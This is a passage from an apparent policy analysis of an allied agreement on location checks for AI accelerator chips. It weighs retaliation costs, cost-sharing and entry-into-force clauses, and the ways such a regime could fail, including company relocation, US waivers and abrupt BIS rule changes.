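Chinese retaliation could easily change these results. Suppose it costs each member $30 million a year, less than 0.025% of South Korea's annual exports to China. If no others joined, going first would never be the cheapest plan, and joining late would be cheaper than staying out only if the chance of US action were above 70%. American retaliation could be just as disproportionate. Nobody knows well how much retaliation by either country would cost, yet these costs matter more than that of the feature, which engineers can estimate fairly closely.

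The calculation also treats US action as a penalty for countries that stay out, but the Chip Security Act would probably cover foreign designers whatever their governments did. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) say the act has become more likely to pass since November, when reports emerged of Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Once the act applied, staying out would no longer spare designers the cost of the features or the loss of customers who dislike them. The government would mainly be choosing whether American or domestic officials check its companies' chips. Joining would be the better choice if Washington recognised the domestic checks, but it would add a second layer of paperwork if Washington did not.

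### Offers that could change the answer

Sharing the engineering would help modestly. If a common firmware kit and landmark network cut the annual cost from $10 million to $3 million, a government with no partners would need a 33% chance of US action to join late, instead of 40%, and a 66% chance to join first, instead of 80%. Licensing relief worth $20 million a year to members would halve the original thresholds, to 20% and 40%. Dropping the November licence requirement for members' chips in Malaysia and Singapore could provide some of that value at no cost to the US budget.

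Funding would help small firms cover their fixed costs. Even at $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, a landmark network for all seven jurisdictions would cost little compared with their chip programmes. Governments could split that cost in proportion to the number of chips each has registered, and could also pay for each small designer's first laboratory test.

Phased thresholds would also help small firms. During the first two years, companies that ship fewer than, say, 50,000 accelerators a year could rely on audits. If members preferred to exempt these companies altogether at first, they could still require an audit when one customer's order exceeds BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP.

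An entry-into-force clause might do more than any of these, and it requires no spending. The duties would begin only when five of the seven governments had passed the necessary laws, so no parliament would have to subject its designers to them alone. If the clause required all seven, one slow government could hold up the rest, so the number should be lower.

Members would also want some protection against retaliation. An EU law in force since December 2023 lets the bloc answer economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions. The other members could promise to consult within days and to keep their own companies from taking over a punished member's sales in China. When China restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron in 2023, US officials reportedly urged Seoul to keep Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. Such promises are hard to enforce. *Why Singapore is the only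 Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) quotes Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, as saying that Pax Silica's growth would depend on concrete mechanisms "such as financing, standards, or procurement coordination". A chip agreement could offer all three.

### How the regime could come apart

A chip designer could leave the regime by moving its headquarters, because the agreement would assign each chip to the country where its seller is based. In 2020 the organisation behind RISC-V, the open chip standard that Tenstorrent uses, moved from Delaware to Switzerland because members outside the United States worried about American trade restrictions. A chip designer that did the same would escape its old government's inspectors but not the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Members could discourage such moves by keeping a company responsible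 for any chip it had begun designing before it left.

Chip designers might also move to the United States. The June text of the Chip Security Act would make attestation easier for American-headquartered operators, and the November rule exempts their data centres in the five listed countries. These advantages go to chip buyers, but a designer that sells mainly to American cloud companies might want to be near them. Allied governments would then have fewer firms to regulate and would lose engineers to the United States.

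American exceptions could do more damage than relocation. The H200 sales to China began as an American exception, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes them as a "contested loophole". In 2025 Washington also agreed to supply very large numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If it let a Gulf buyer take Nvidia chips without location checks, Rebellions would still have to include those checks on chips it offered the same buyer. The agreement should therefore automatically extend any waiver for one member's chips to every other member's chips sold to the same buyer.

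It is harder to write a clause that protects against sudden changes of policy. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A Korean official who had spent a year negotiating recognition with BIS would not have learned from those talks that other departments were about to change the rules.

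This uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, because a government can't easily undo a law it has passed when Washington changes course. Members could require a year's notice before anyone withdraws recognition or licensing relief, except in an emergency. Even then, the last allied country outside the regime would have a reason to hold out, because it would be the only friendly source of untracked accelerators. The illustrative figures assume that outsiders lose more orders from members than they gain from buyers who dislike tracking, which may be wrong for that country.
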